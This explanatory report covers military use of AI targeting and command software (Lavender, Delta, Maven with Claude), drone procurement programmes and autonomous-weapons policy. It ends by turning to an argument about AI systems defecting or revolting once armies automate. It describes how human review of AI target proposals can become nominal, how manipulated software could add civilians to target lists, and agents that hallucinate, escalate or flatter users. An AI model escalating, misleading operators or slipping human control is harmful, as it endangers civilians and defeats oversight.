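
Unit 8200 has also worked on a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, from March 2025, reported that the unit was training it on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. A former military intelligence technologist said in a public talk that he had overseen the project, according to the Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. The Jerusalem Post reported that the training data included Lebanese dialects and that the model was meant to answer questions about the people under surveillance.

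Such a model could make an analyst's review faster but less independent. An analyst could ask it whether a man Lavender had marked was a militant and get an answer in seconds. But if the model and Lavender drew on the same intercepted calls, they could make the same mistake, and the analyst might take their agreement as confirmation. The reports do not show that Israel has used the model to choose targets.

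Unit 8200 stored a huge archive of the intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud, and three sources from the unit said the archive had helped prepare airstrikes, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft cut off the unit's access to cloud services in September 2025, as +972 Magazine reported.

Much less is known about Lebanon. PressTV's *Israeli command system identified 850,000 targets during Gaza and Lebanon wars* (2026) attributes the figure of 850,000 to Elbit Systems, the Israeli arms manufacturer that supplies the system. PressTV is Iranian state media, and Elbit has a commercial interest in promoting the system. The figure can't be a count of separate buildings approved for attack, because it is more than three times the number of buildings in Gaza. Ben Daniel cites a United Nations analysis which found that about 193,000 buildings, or 78 per cent of all structures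 in Gaza, had been damaged or destroyed by July 2025, which implies a total of about 247,000. The system may have counted every detection, including repeated sightings of the same vehicle or person.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the joint American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The monthly figure averages about 430 a day, almost the same as in the first five weeks in Gaza. O'Connor credits the American Maven command system, and it is unclear whether Israel's tools played any part. Lavender would be difficult to use in Iran because it depends on surveillance of almost an entire population. Former officials told O'Connor that the people using such systems may be unable to keep up. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues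 that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation.

### What the army delegated

Human Rights Watch points out that none of these tools is an autonomous weapon, because they only supply information and people carry out the attacks. If the military's account is right, the army used the software to search for targets, and people made every judgement about the results.

If the officers are right, the army also delegated to the software the judgement that a particular man was a militant. People still set the threshold and decided whether to attack targets at home, how many civilians the army could kill along with each target, and which bomb to use. These decisions covered thousands of people at once, and an officer who approved an individual name was mostly applying them.

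One officer in *NAZA* described hundreds of cases in which he knew from surveillance that families were going about their lives, with a television on or a baby crying, and cleared the strike anyway. A more accurate version of Lavender would not have changed his decisions.

The share of proposals that analysts rejected would show more clearly how much they delegated to the software. If Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of people and analysts examined each person independently, they should have rejected thousands, but if B.'s experience was typical, they rejected almost nobody except women. The military could publish the share without revealing how the software works.

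A nominal check also offers little protection against faulty or manipulated software. If an error added 1,000 civilian men to the target list, a reviewer who checked only their sex would approve them all. The software could then influence whom the air force killed, but it could not attack by itself, because people still had to load the bombs and fly the aircraft.

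## Command software and language models

Israel's software proposed targets, but someone still had to match each target with a weapon that could reach it. Command software collects reports from sensors and soldiers, puts them on a shared map, and helps people decide which drone, gun or crew should attack each target.

Much of the value of command software comes from combining reports that mean little separately. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a tree line hides a gun, or odds of 1 to 9. A drone then films a truck stopping there, which is four times as likely if there is a gun as if there is not. Microphones pick up a shot from that direction, which is five times as likely if there is a gun. Multiplying the odds by four and then by five gives 20 to 9, or a 69 per cent chance. Either report alone would have left the chance below 40 per cent. This only works if the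 reports are independent. If two units log the same truck and the software counts it twice, the chance rises to 90 per cent without any new evidence.

### One Russian soldier in Delta

Delta, Ukraine's command software, began as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It now takes in drone video, satellite images, radio intercepts, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Méheut and Konovalova (2026) follow one target through Delta in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, written for The New York Times.

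Screens in an underground command post of the First Separate Assault Regiment showed live drone video, with coloured frames marking Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and anything hard to tell apart in orange. A frame flashed red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and Delta marked them with a diamond on the map that every unit nearby could see. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

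The software proposed only the red frame. The duty officer decided to treat the soldier as a target, and later to involve the other two units. The article does not say who ordered the launch, but according to CSIS, a commander does so in a typical FPV strike. Delta showed the target to everyone nearby, and people seem to have chosen which drones to send.

In this attack, Delta automated the passing of messages more than the decisions. That still saves a lot of time. A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that the first artillery rounds used to come at least 20 minutes after a unit reported a Russian position, and now come after three to five. A soldier walking at 5 kilometres per hour can get 1.7 kilometres away in 20 minutes but only about 330 metres in four, so the area he could be in is 25 times smaller. These times are one officer's estimate, and some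 of the improvement may come from better drones and more practised crews.

Delta also keeps a history of each target. An officer who clicks on a Russian howitzer can see when someone first spotted it, how often Ukrainian units have attacked it, and which units did so. This helps crews avoid wasting drones on a gun that is already out of action.

Recognition software called Avengers searches the video for Russian equipment. In September 2024, Ukrainian officials said it was identifying up to 12,000 items a week, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A year later, Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said automatic detection found 70 per cent of individual pieces of equipment, in 2.2 seconds on average. It did not yet work at night.

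United24 Media, which reported Shmyhal's figures, also put verified targets in Delta at 130,000 in two months, or about 2,100 a day. Ukraine's confirmed drone strikes averaged about 2,250 a day in 2025, so most of those strikes probably pass through Delta. A fault in the software could slow much of the army at once, although units could go back to radio calls and separate maps.

Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. Its drone units also use Glaz/Groza, a set of tools that civilians developed. CSIS reports that Russia has effectively shelved a 20-year-old project to connect all its forces in favour of these simpler tools. Bondar, who co-wrote that analysis, told The New York Times that Ukraine still had the better system.

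### Maven and the war with Iran

The main American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find and track objects in surveillance images and video. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record by September, with its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the ceiling on Palantir's contract had already risen from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

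Maven draws on more than 179 data feeds, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, cited in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Software marks a potential target in one of these feeds, and a soldier called a targeter accepts or rejects it on screen. Analysts then check the intelligence, lawyers review the proposed attack and a commander makes the final decision, according to Global Security Review. This is the official procedure, but urgent strikes may allow less time for each step.

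| Step | Delta, in the attack on the soldier | Maven, by the official procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Software frames him in drone video | Software marks an object in images or video |
| Identify | A duty officer logs his position | A targeter accepts the proposal and analysts check it |
| Decide | Probably a commander | Lawyers review the attack and a commander approves it |
| Strike | Crews send three drones | A crew fires the weapon |

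Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. "Process" could mean anything from marking an object to preparing a complete target file. In the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in about the first week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Even with the uncertainty about "process", Maven could handle far more targets than American forces were attacking, so the supply of proposed targets no longer limited the bombing.

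The extra proposals leave analysts less time for each one unless the staff grows too. If 100 analysts work eight hours a day, they have 48 minutes for each of 1,000 targets but less than ten minutes for each of 5,000. The military would need 500 analysts to keep spending 48 minutes on each target. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

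Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. But a careful reviewer can still approve a bad target if the records are wrong. A missile hit a school near an Iranian military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. Some speculated that Claude was involved, but the technology scholar Kevin Baker blames old data in Maven, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, and nobody had updated the database. If Baker is right, the mistake was human, but the faster system left less time to notice it.

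Maven's use has spread well beyond targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official's count of users, and Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. These figures show how much the military depends on Maven, but they don't show how far it has automated decisions. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the important change would be using Maven to direct attacks, rather than to find targets for people to review. CSIS considers it poorly suited to directing attacks at present, because its makers built it for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions or coordinating thousands of drones.

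### The new targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg revealed this in June, based on internal documents, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The text remains unpublished, so its content is known only from Bloomberg's account and articles based on it.

According to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), the doctrine states that humans initiate actions under the present rules, but raises the possibility of moving to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, from the software company blog SoftwareSeni, claims that commanders already only monitor strikes that AI has started, which contradicts the wording about present rules. The doctrine probably prepares for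 AI-initiated strikes but does not yet authorise them.

### Whether the software is a weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that command software should count as an autonomous weapon if it selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon's directive already defines autonomous weapons this way, but people usually apply the definition to drones and missiles. Bondar and Mande expect that command software will soon combine sensor data, choose targets and order attacks without an operator. Rules that cover only the drone would then not apply to the software that chose the target.

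If command software chose all the coordinates for 100 simple drones and launched them with nobody approving the attacks, the force as a whole would be selecting its own targets, even though each drone could only fly to the coordinates it received. An inspector who examined the drones one by one would therefore not find an autonomous weapon.

By this standard, however, neither Delta nor Maven is currently an autonomous weapon, because people approve the targets. The standard closes a gap that will matter when people stop approving attacks. Bondar and Mande also propose a much broader standard, under which the directive would cover any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This would include both systems, but it could also include a program that sends fuel trucks to an airbase, and it would put a great deal of ordinary military software through weapons reviews.

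Global Security Review takes the opposing view that such software is decision support, noting that the US Army's targeting manual leaves final approval to commanders. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This fits the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

Requiring human approval assumes that the approval is a real decision. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that technology may drive human decisions when people and machines work at different speeds.

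Reviewers also see only what the software shows them. If it ranks 5,000 possible targets and the staff have time to review only the top 500, no one checks the other 4,500. A real missile launcher mistakenly ranked 3,000th would escape attack, and rules about approving strikes would not catch the error.

An army could test which description fits by adding 100 false targets to the reviewers' queue during an exercise. "Decision support" would be accurate if the reviewers rejected 95 of them, but if they rejected only five, the software would in effect be choosing the targets, regardless of the rules.

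The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the autonomous weapons directive to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst calls this a "big change". A Senate committee adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would write the existing directive into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The House version is closer to what Bondar and Mande want. Noah Tan argues in Just Security that the current definitions are mostly sound, but he too finds it unclear how they apply to AI agents that plan and carry out operations in several steps.

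### Recognition models and language models

The software on a drone and the software Tan has in mind are both called AI, but they can do very different things. A drone's recognition model can only mark objects in an image for other code to steer towards, and it has no representation of a war, an order or the future.

A language model learns to predict text, and in doing so learns enough about the world to answer questions, write programs and make plans. It becomes an agent when developers let it use other software in a loop. It receives a goal, chooses an action such as searching a database, reads the result and chooses the next action, continuing until it judges that it has achieved the goal. An officer could ask such an agent to stop supplies from reaching a town. The agent could find the bridges on the map, check which drones are in range, compare several plans and, if it had permission,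 send the orders.

Language models are also much larger than detectors. The small version of YOLOv5, the detector family that Russia's V2U drone uses, has about 7 million adjustable numbers. The largest language models have hundreds of billions or more, far too many for the computer on a cheap drone. They therefore run in data centres and connect to command software, where one model can influence many weapons.

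An agent's mistakes are also harder to foresee. It can misunderstand its goal and competently pursue the wrong one through many steps, or write a convincing summary of evidence that does not exist. Manson says the US military knows that AI tends to hallucinate, escalate and tell users what they want to hear, but that the military has no sufficient fix for any of them.

### What armed forces let language models do

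What a language model could do in a war depends largely on its permissions. An army can let it read data, propose actions or carry them out. Most known military uses involve the first two.

The widest use is on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. More than 1.3 million personnel used it in its first five months and set up hundreds of thousands of agents, according to a Pentagon statement cited by Fudan University. The number of agents is a poor measure of their power, since one that sorts emails counts the same as one that drafts an attack plan. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that during the war with Iran, technical experts also built dozens of prototype apps alongside staff at the command that moves American troops and supplies.

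Some uses are closer to the decision to attack. Besides its use in Maven, Claude reportedly helped in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that uses agents to suggest targets. In Ukraine, the defence ministry's AI centre has developed SPECTR, a chatbot that answers questions using Delta's data. As of August, commanders were due to start testing it soon for planning attacks. In all these cases, the software reportedly provides information or proposes options.

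Just Security noted in July that there were no reports of the United States deploying fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon had not directly ruled it out. Outsiders may find it harder to follow any change in permissions. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, and that experts urged it to publish the kind of information its predecessor had published.

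### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises what followed from the court's opinion:

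| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demands the new term by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days |

The disagreement was about who sets the limits on the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could have included running one with Claude. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule that out even if the Pentagon's own rules did not.

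American forces reportedly used Claude for targeting on the first day of the war with Iran, two days after Anthropic had refused the new terms. Helping Maven process thousands of targets could be compatible with Anthropic's ban, because a commander must approve what Maven proposes. Under Bondar and Mande's broader proposal, the same work would fall under the rules for autonomous weapons.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had issued two designations against it under separate legal powers. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful and called it retaliation for protected speech, according to Isenberg's *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a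 national security risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the decision supports restrictions on the use of Claude both by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider its ruling. The company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

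Even if Anthropic won, language models could still be used in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon now buys models from several companies, partly to avoid depending on one, and a supplier with looser terms than Anthropic's could allow this use.

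## From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States has the world's largest military budget, but it has announced far more cheap uncrewed systems than it has received. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, an initiative to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops by fielding "multiple thousands" of these systems within about two years. Three years later, the Pentagon is planning a military command for autonomous warfare.

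Headlines about these programmes often give the money the Pentagon has requested or the number of drones it plans to buy, but Congress may appropriate much less and manufacturers may deliver late.

### Replicator

The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes to Replicator in fiscal 2023, secured $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Even if the Pentagon had received all of this, the three-year total of $1 billion would be about a thousandth of the 2026 defence budget.

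Replicator was also buying a different class of machine from most of Ukraine's. If the first $500 million had paid for 3,000 systems and nothing else, each would have cost about $167,000, while a Ukrainian FPV drone with built-in terminal guidance sold for $448 in 2025.

Officials named only some of the systems they chose. These include AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 attack drone, Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones, and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. The Pentagon reportedly also chose Anduril's Dive-LD underwater vehicle and the DroneHunter F700, which counters other drones. Seven more companies worked on software. The Pentagon kept the other systems secret for security reasons, and some members of Congress complained that they could not get enough information to oversee the initiative.

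The military had fielded only hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline, according to a former defence official cited by the Congressional Research Service. There is no official count to check this against. If the official is right, the total was below 1,000, less than half the minimum of 2,000 implied by Replicator's promise of "multiple thousands".

Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had predicted this in October 2023, when he told Congress that the Pentagon's purchasing system could meet such a timetable only in very limited cases and by working outside its normal rules. Some potential suppliers found the Pentagon's approach "very disorganized and confusing". An opinion article in Defense One (2026) blames the lack of a permanent home and consistent funding. These explanations concern how the Pentagon buys things and give little reason to think that the technology itself held Replicator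 back.

A second part of the initiative, for defence against small drones, began in September 2024. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved its resources to a new task force in August 2025, and its first purchase followed in January 2026.

### What the Replicator systems could do alone

The Pentagon called the first group of machines "all-domain, attritable autonomous" systems. "Attritable" means cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. The Pentagon used the word "autonomous" before anyone had chosen the systems, and the two best-known attack drones do not meet its definition of an autonomous weapon.

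Operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security. If the drone then lost its link, it could keep pursuing the selected target, much like a Ukrainian FPV drone with a guidance module. The Altius's operator reportedly approves each attack. Both drones are therefore semi-autonomous in use.

The Dive-LD probably navigates by itself more than either of these, because radio signals do not travel far through seawater. This does not indicate whether it could choose something to attack.

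Many people expected faster progress. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. At the time, the military's AI mostly helped people interpret information. "There's no AI running around on its own," said Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot.

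As of July 2026, the United States was not known to have deployed such weapons for attack, though projects such as Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis, could change this. The forecast has not clearly failed, since "the next few years" has no end date and the Pentagon might not announce its first such weapon.

### A request for $54.6 billion

In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Its budget for fiscal 2026 was $225.9 million. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this might be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

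The comparison exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together money for "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and maintenance. Without the group, some of that money would presumably have appeared elsewhere in the budget.

Only $1.0 billion of the request was ordinary annual funding. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 per cent, depended on a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. By early September, the House and two congressional committees had each backed the $1.0 billion, but Congress had enacted neither part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

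Congress now looks unlikely to approve the larger part of the funding. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion reconciliation bill that was to include it is "not going to happen" (Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026)). Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for a reconciliation bill (Beinart's *Coons* (2026)).

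As a partial replacement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill includes an additional $3 billion for the group, spread across the military services, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. If this comes on top of the $1.0 billion, the group would get about $4 billion, which is 7 per cent of what the Pentagon requested but almost 18 times the group's 2026 budget.

Even an approved reconciliation bill would not have paid for drones quickly. Congress passed one with money for defence in 2025, but the Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the government had committed only half of those funds almost a year later. The Senate's defence policy bill would add another obstacle by limiting the group's funds until the Pentagon hands over reports that earlier laws required.

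### Drone Dominance

The Pentagon's other main programme, Drone Dominance, buys small armed drones that cost about as much as Ukraine's more expensive models. It began in late 2025 with a budget of $1.1 billion. Manufacturers compete in four rounds called Gauntlets, and the winners get orders. The first round began at Fort Benning in February 2026. The Pentagon invited 25 companies, and 11 of them made the final ranking.

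The Pentagon then ordered 30,000 drones. By mid-June it had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more to the military services, according to *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026). Component shortages slowed the rest. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that by August only three companies had filled their orders. Two manufacturers, Neros and UDD, had delivered 2,400 and 2,000 drones, together about 15 per cent of the 30,000. The total for all eleven companies must be higher, but there seems to be no published figure.

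After the second Gauntlet, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more drones (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The last round is the largest, at 150,000 drones, and just three companies might share it (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon could award just 3 vendors for biggest phase of Drone Dominance*).

Officials have described the final goal in different ways. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, aims to field more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee gives the same number but a purchase date of January 2028. DefenseScoop (2026) put the goal at more than 300,000.

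A total of 300,000 drones fits the programme's plans better than 200,000. The first, second and fourth rounds would come to 240,000, and a third round of at least 60,000 would bring the total to at least 300,000. For 300,000 drones, the budget would allow about $3,700 each, which is between the initial target price of $5,000 and the later one of $3,000. For 200,000, it would allow $5,500 each, which is above even the initial target.

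The Department of War describes these drones as "artificial intelligence-enabled", which could mean terminal guidance, target recognition or only help with steering. In the first Gauntlet, military operators flew the drones. A piloted American FPV drone is no more autonomous than a piloted Ukrainian one, and the large orders are not evidence that the United States is buying weapons that select their own targets.

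### 25,000 systems for the Middle East

In November 2026 the Pentagon announced its largest delivery so far, of over 25,000 autonomous and counter-drone systems, to the area covered by CENTCOM, the command responsible for American forces in the Middle East, as Seapower reported in *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). DRPM-UxS is an office for uncrewed systems that Hegseth created in the summer, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026).

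More than 24,000 of the systems were counter-drone defences, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The rest were over 1,300 one-way attack drones, about 5 per cent of the total, and more than 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. The delivery cost roughly $782 million, but the announcement did not divide this sum between attack and defence.

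These attack drones are for long-range strikes. In December 2025, the military sent its first squadron of them, a cheap model called LUCAS, to the Middle East. Because of their range, they probably navigate by themselves for much of the flight, as Ukraine's and Russia's long-range drones do. The Pentagon has not claimed that they choose what to hit.

### How long Ukraine would take to use them

| | Requested or planned | Appropriated | Ordered | Delivered |
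|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | $1 billion in all; "multiple thousands" of systems | $200 million for 2024, plus any approved transfers | No public total | Hundreds by summer 2025 |
| DAWG, 2026 | No figure found | $225.9 million | No public total | No public total |
| DAWG, 2027 | $54.6 billion | Nothing by September 2026 | None from this money | None from this money |
| Drone Dominance | 200,000 to over 300,000 drones | Programme budget of $1.1 billion | 30,000, with about 60,000 more planned | At least 4,400 by August 2026 |
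| CENTCOM deliveries, 2026 | No figure found | About $782 million spent | No separate total | Over 1,300 attack drones, 100 sea vehicles and 24,000 counter-drone systems |

CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. At 200,000 a month, the lowest number that fits, it uses about 280 an hour. If Replicator delivered 500 systems in two years, they would last Ukraine less than two hours. The 4,400 drones from Neros and UDD would last about 16 hours. The 30,000 drones in the first Drone Dominance order would last about four and a half days, even if all of them had arrived by now.

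Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type long-range attack drones in October 2025, or 171 a day. At that pace, the 1,300 similar American drones would last just under eight days.

These ratios measure numbers of drones, not military strength. The United States relies much more than Ukraine on crewed aircraft and expensive missiles, and a Switchblade 600 can do things that a $448 drone can't. The United States is also not fighting a war that uses up drones at Ukraine's rate, so it has less reason to buy millions that will soon be out of date. But the ratios show that the country with the largest military budget has not yet built a large force of cheap drones, whether controlled by people or software.

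### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth told Congress in April 2026 that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare within an existing command. In a speech on 30 September, he instead proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in today's American forces (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The new command would have some of the powers of a military service, such as the Army or Navy.

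A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the team's timetable, dated 30 November:

| Deadline | Step |
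|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operating capability |

The command does not exist yet. "Initial operating capability" usually means that an organisation can begin part of its work. A new unified combatant command also needs a law. West and his deputy wrote that if Congress does not pass one, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. He could probably put someone in charge of drone programmes this way, but creating a command with its own legal powers would be harder.

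The command's approved mission is broader than the autonomous fighting its name suggests. West's memo describes working with industry to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", a phrase that covers both remotely piloted FPV drones and drones that find their own targets. The plan for robotics careers also suggests that the Pentagon expects to need many people to operate and maintain the machines.

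A single command could still speed up automation later. At present each service buys its own drones and often its own control software, so a new feature has to work with several incompatible systems. CSIS had argued that DAWG should build one software layer through which an Army reconnaissance drone could direct a Navy attack drone. If the new command builds that layer, one update could change how thousands of drones behave, which would make it much easier to add automatic target selection to drones the military already owns.

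### The revision of Directive 3000.09

While the Pentagon was asking for more drones, Trump ordered it to revise the rules on how autonomous they may be. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and required him to review it every year.

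It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline. The update was still pending in late July, and the Pentagon had apparently not announced a new version by early December, but he may have issued one without publicising it, as the Pentagon did with its new targeting doctrine in April. The 2023 version is therefore the latest one that the public can read.

Trump's memorandum gives only general instructions for the new text. The military must adopt AI faster, but its systems must respect the chain of command and be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading would rule out a drone that searches for trucks after losing its radio link, because nobody could monitor or correct it. That reading would also rule out many ordinary missiles, so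 the Pentagon is likely to interpret the definition more loosely.

The memorandum also requires the military to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that military forces depend on, or modify it in important ways without the government's approval. This would prevent a supplier from switching off its model during a war. If the model began to behave dangerously, the supplier would also need the government's help to shut it down.

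Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) speculated that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or less risky systems but still require a human in the loop for lethal ones, although the directive contains no such requirement. A Pentagon official made a similar mistake, telling the Washington news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

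If the new wording let an operator select "all military trucks on this road" as a specific target group, a drone that picked its own truck would be classed as semi-autonomous. It would no longer need the special review by senior officials, and the Pentagon could say truthfully that it had not fielded an autonomous weapon.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress may write some of these rules into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also make some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons law, and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons.

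The ban on nuclear decisions is the clearest of these provisions. The provision on planning attacks repeats the directive's phrase without defining how much judgment is appropriate, so an officer who spent 20 seconds on each target might comply. Incident reports could be more useful, because they would give Congress evidence of what the weapons did in addition to the rules for using them.

Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, is not very worried about the next one, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to pass a law that puts people at the centre of decisions to use force. A law would be harder to reverse than a directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that removing people from these decisions would make it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy could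 be out of date within six months.

None of this was law by early September. The House had passed its version of the defence bill in July, but the Senate's had only got through committee.

### China

Replicator was a response to China, but much less is known about China's programmes. China does not publish a detailed weapons budget like the Pentagon's, and its legislature does not release critical reports on late deliveries. Public evidence usually comes from parades, trade fairs and state media, which can show that a drone exists but not how many the army has or whether it can select targets in combat. American officials also have a reason to stress the threat when they ask for money. There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of China's forces that can carry out any given step of an attack autonomously.

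China's ability to make drones is better documented. Ukraine imported far more light drones from China in 2024 alone than these American programmes are known to have delivered. China could probably equip its forces with cheap drones faster than the United States could. Export figures don't show whether it has done so, or how much those drones do without a pilot. According to Bajak, China had not signed an American-led pledge on the responsible military use of AI by November 2023. Neither had Russia, India, Pakistan or Iran, and a refusal to sign does not show what weapons a country has.

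## How far present forces meet the assumptions of the defection argument

People who make the defection argument expect armies to automate, but they rarely say how much of the world's armed force AI systems would need to control before a revolt could succeed. The amount depends on the version of the argument.

### What the authors wrote about armies

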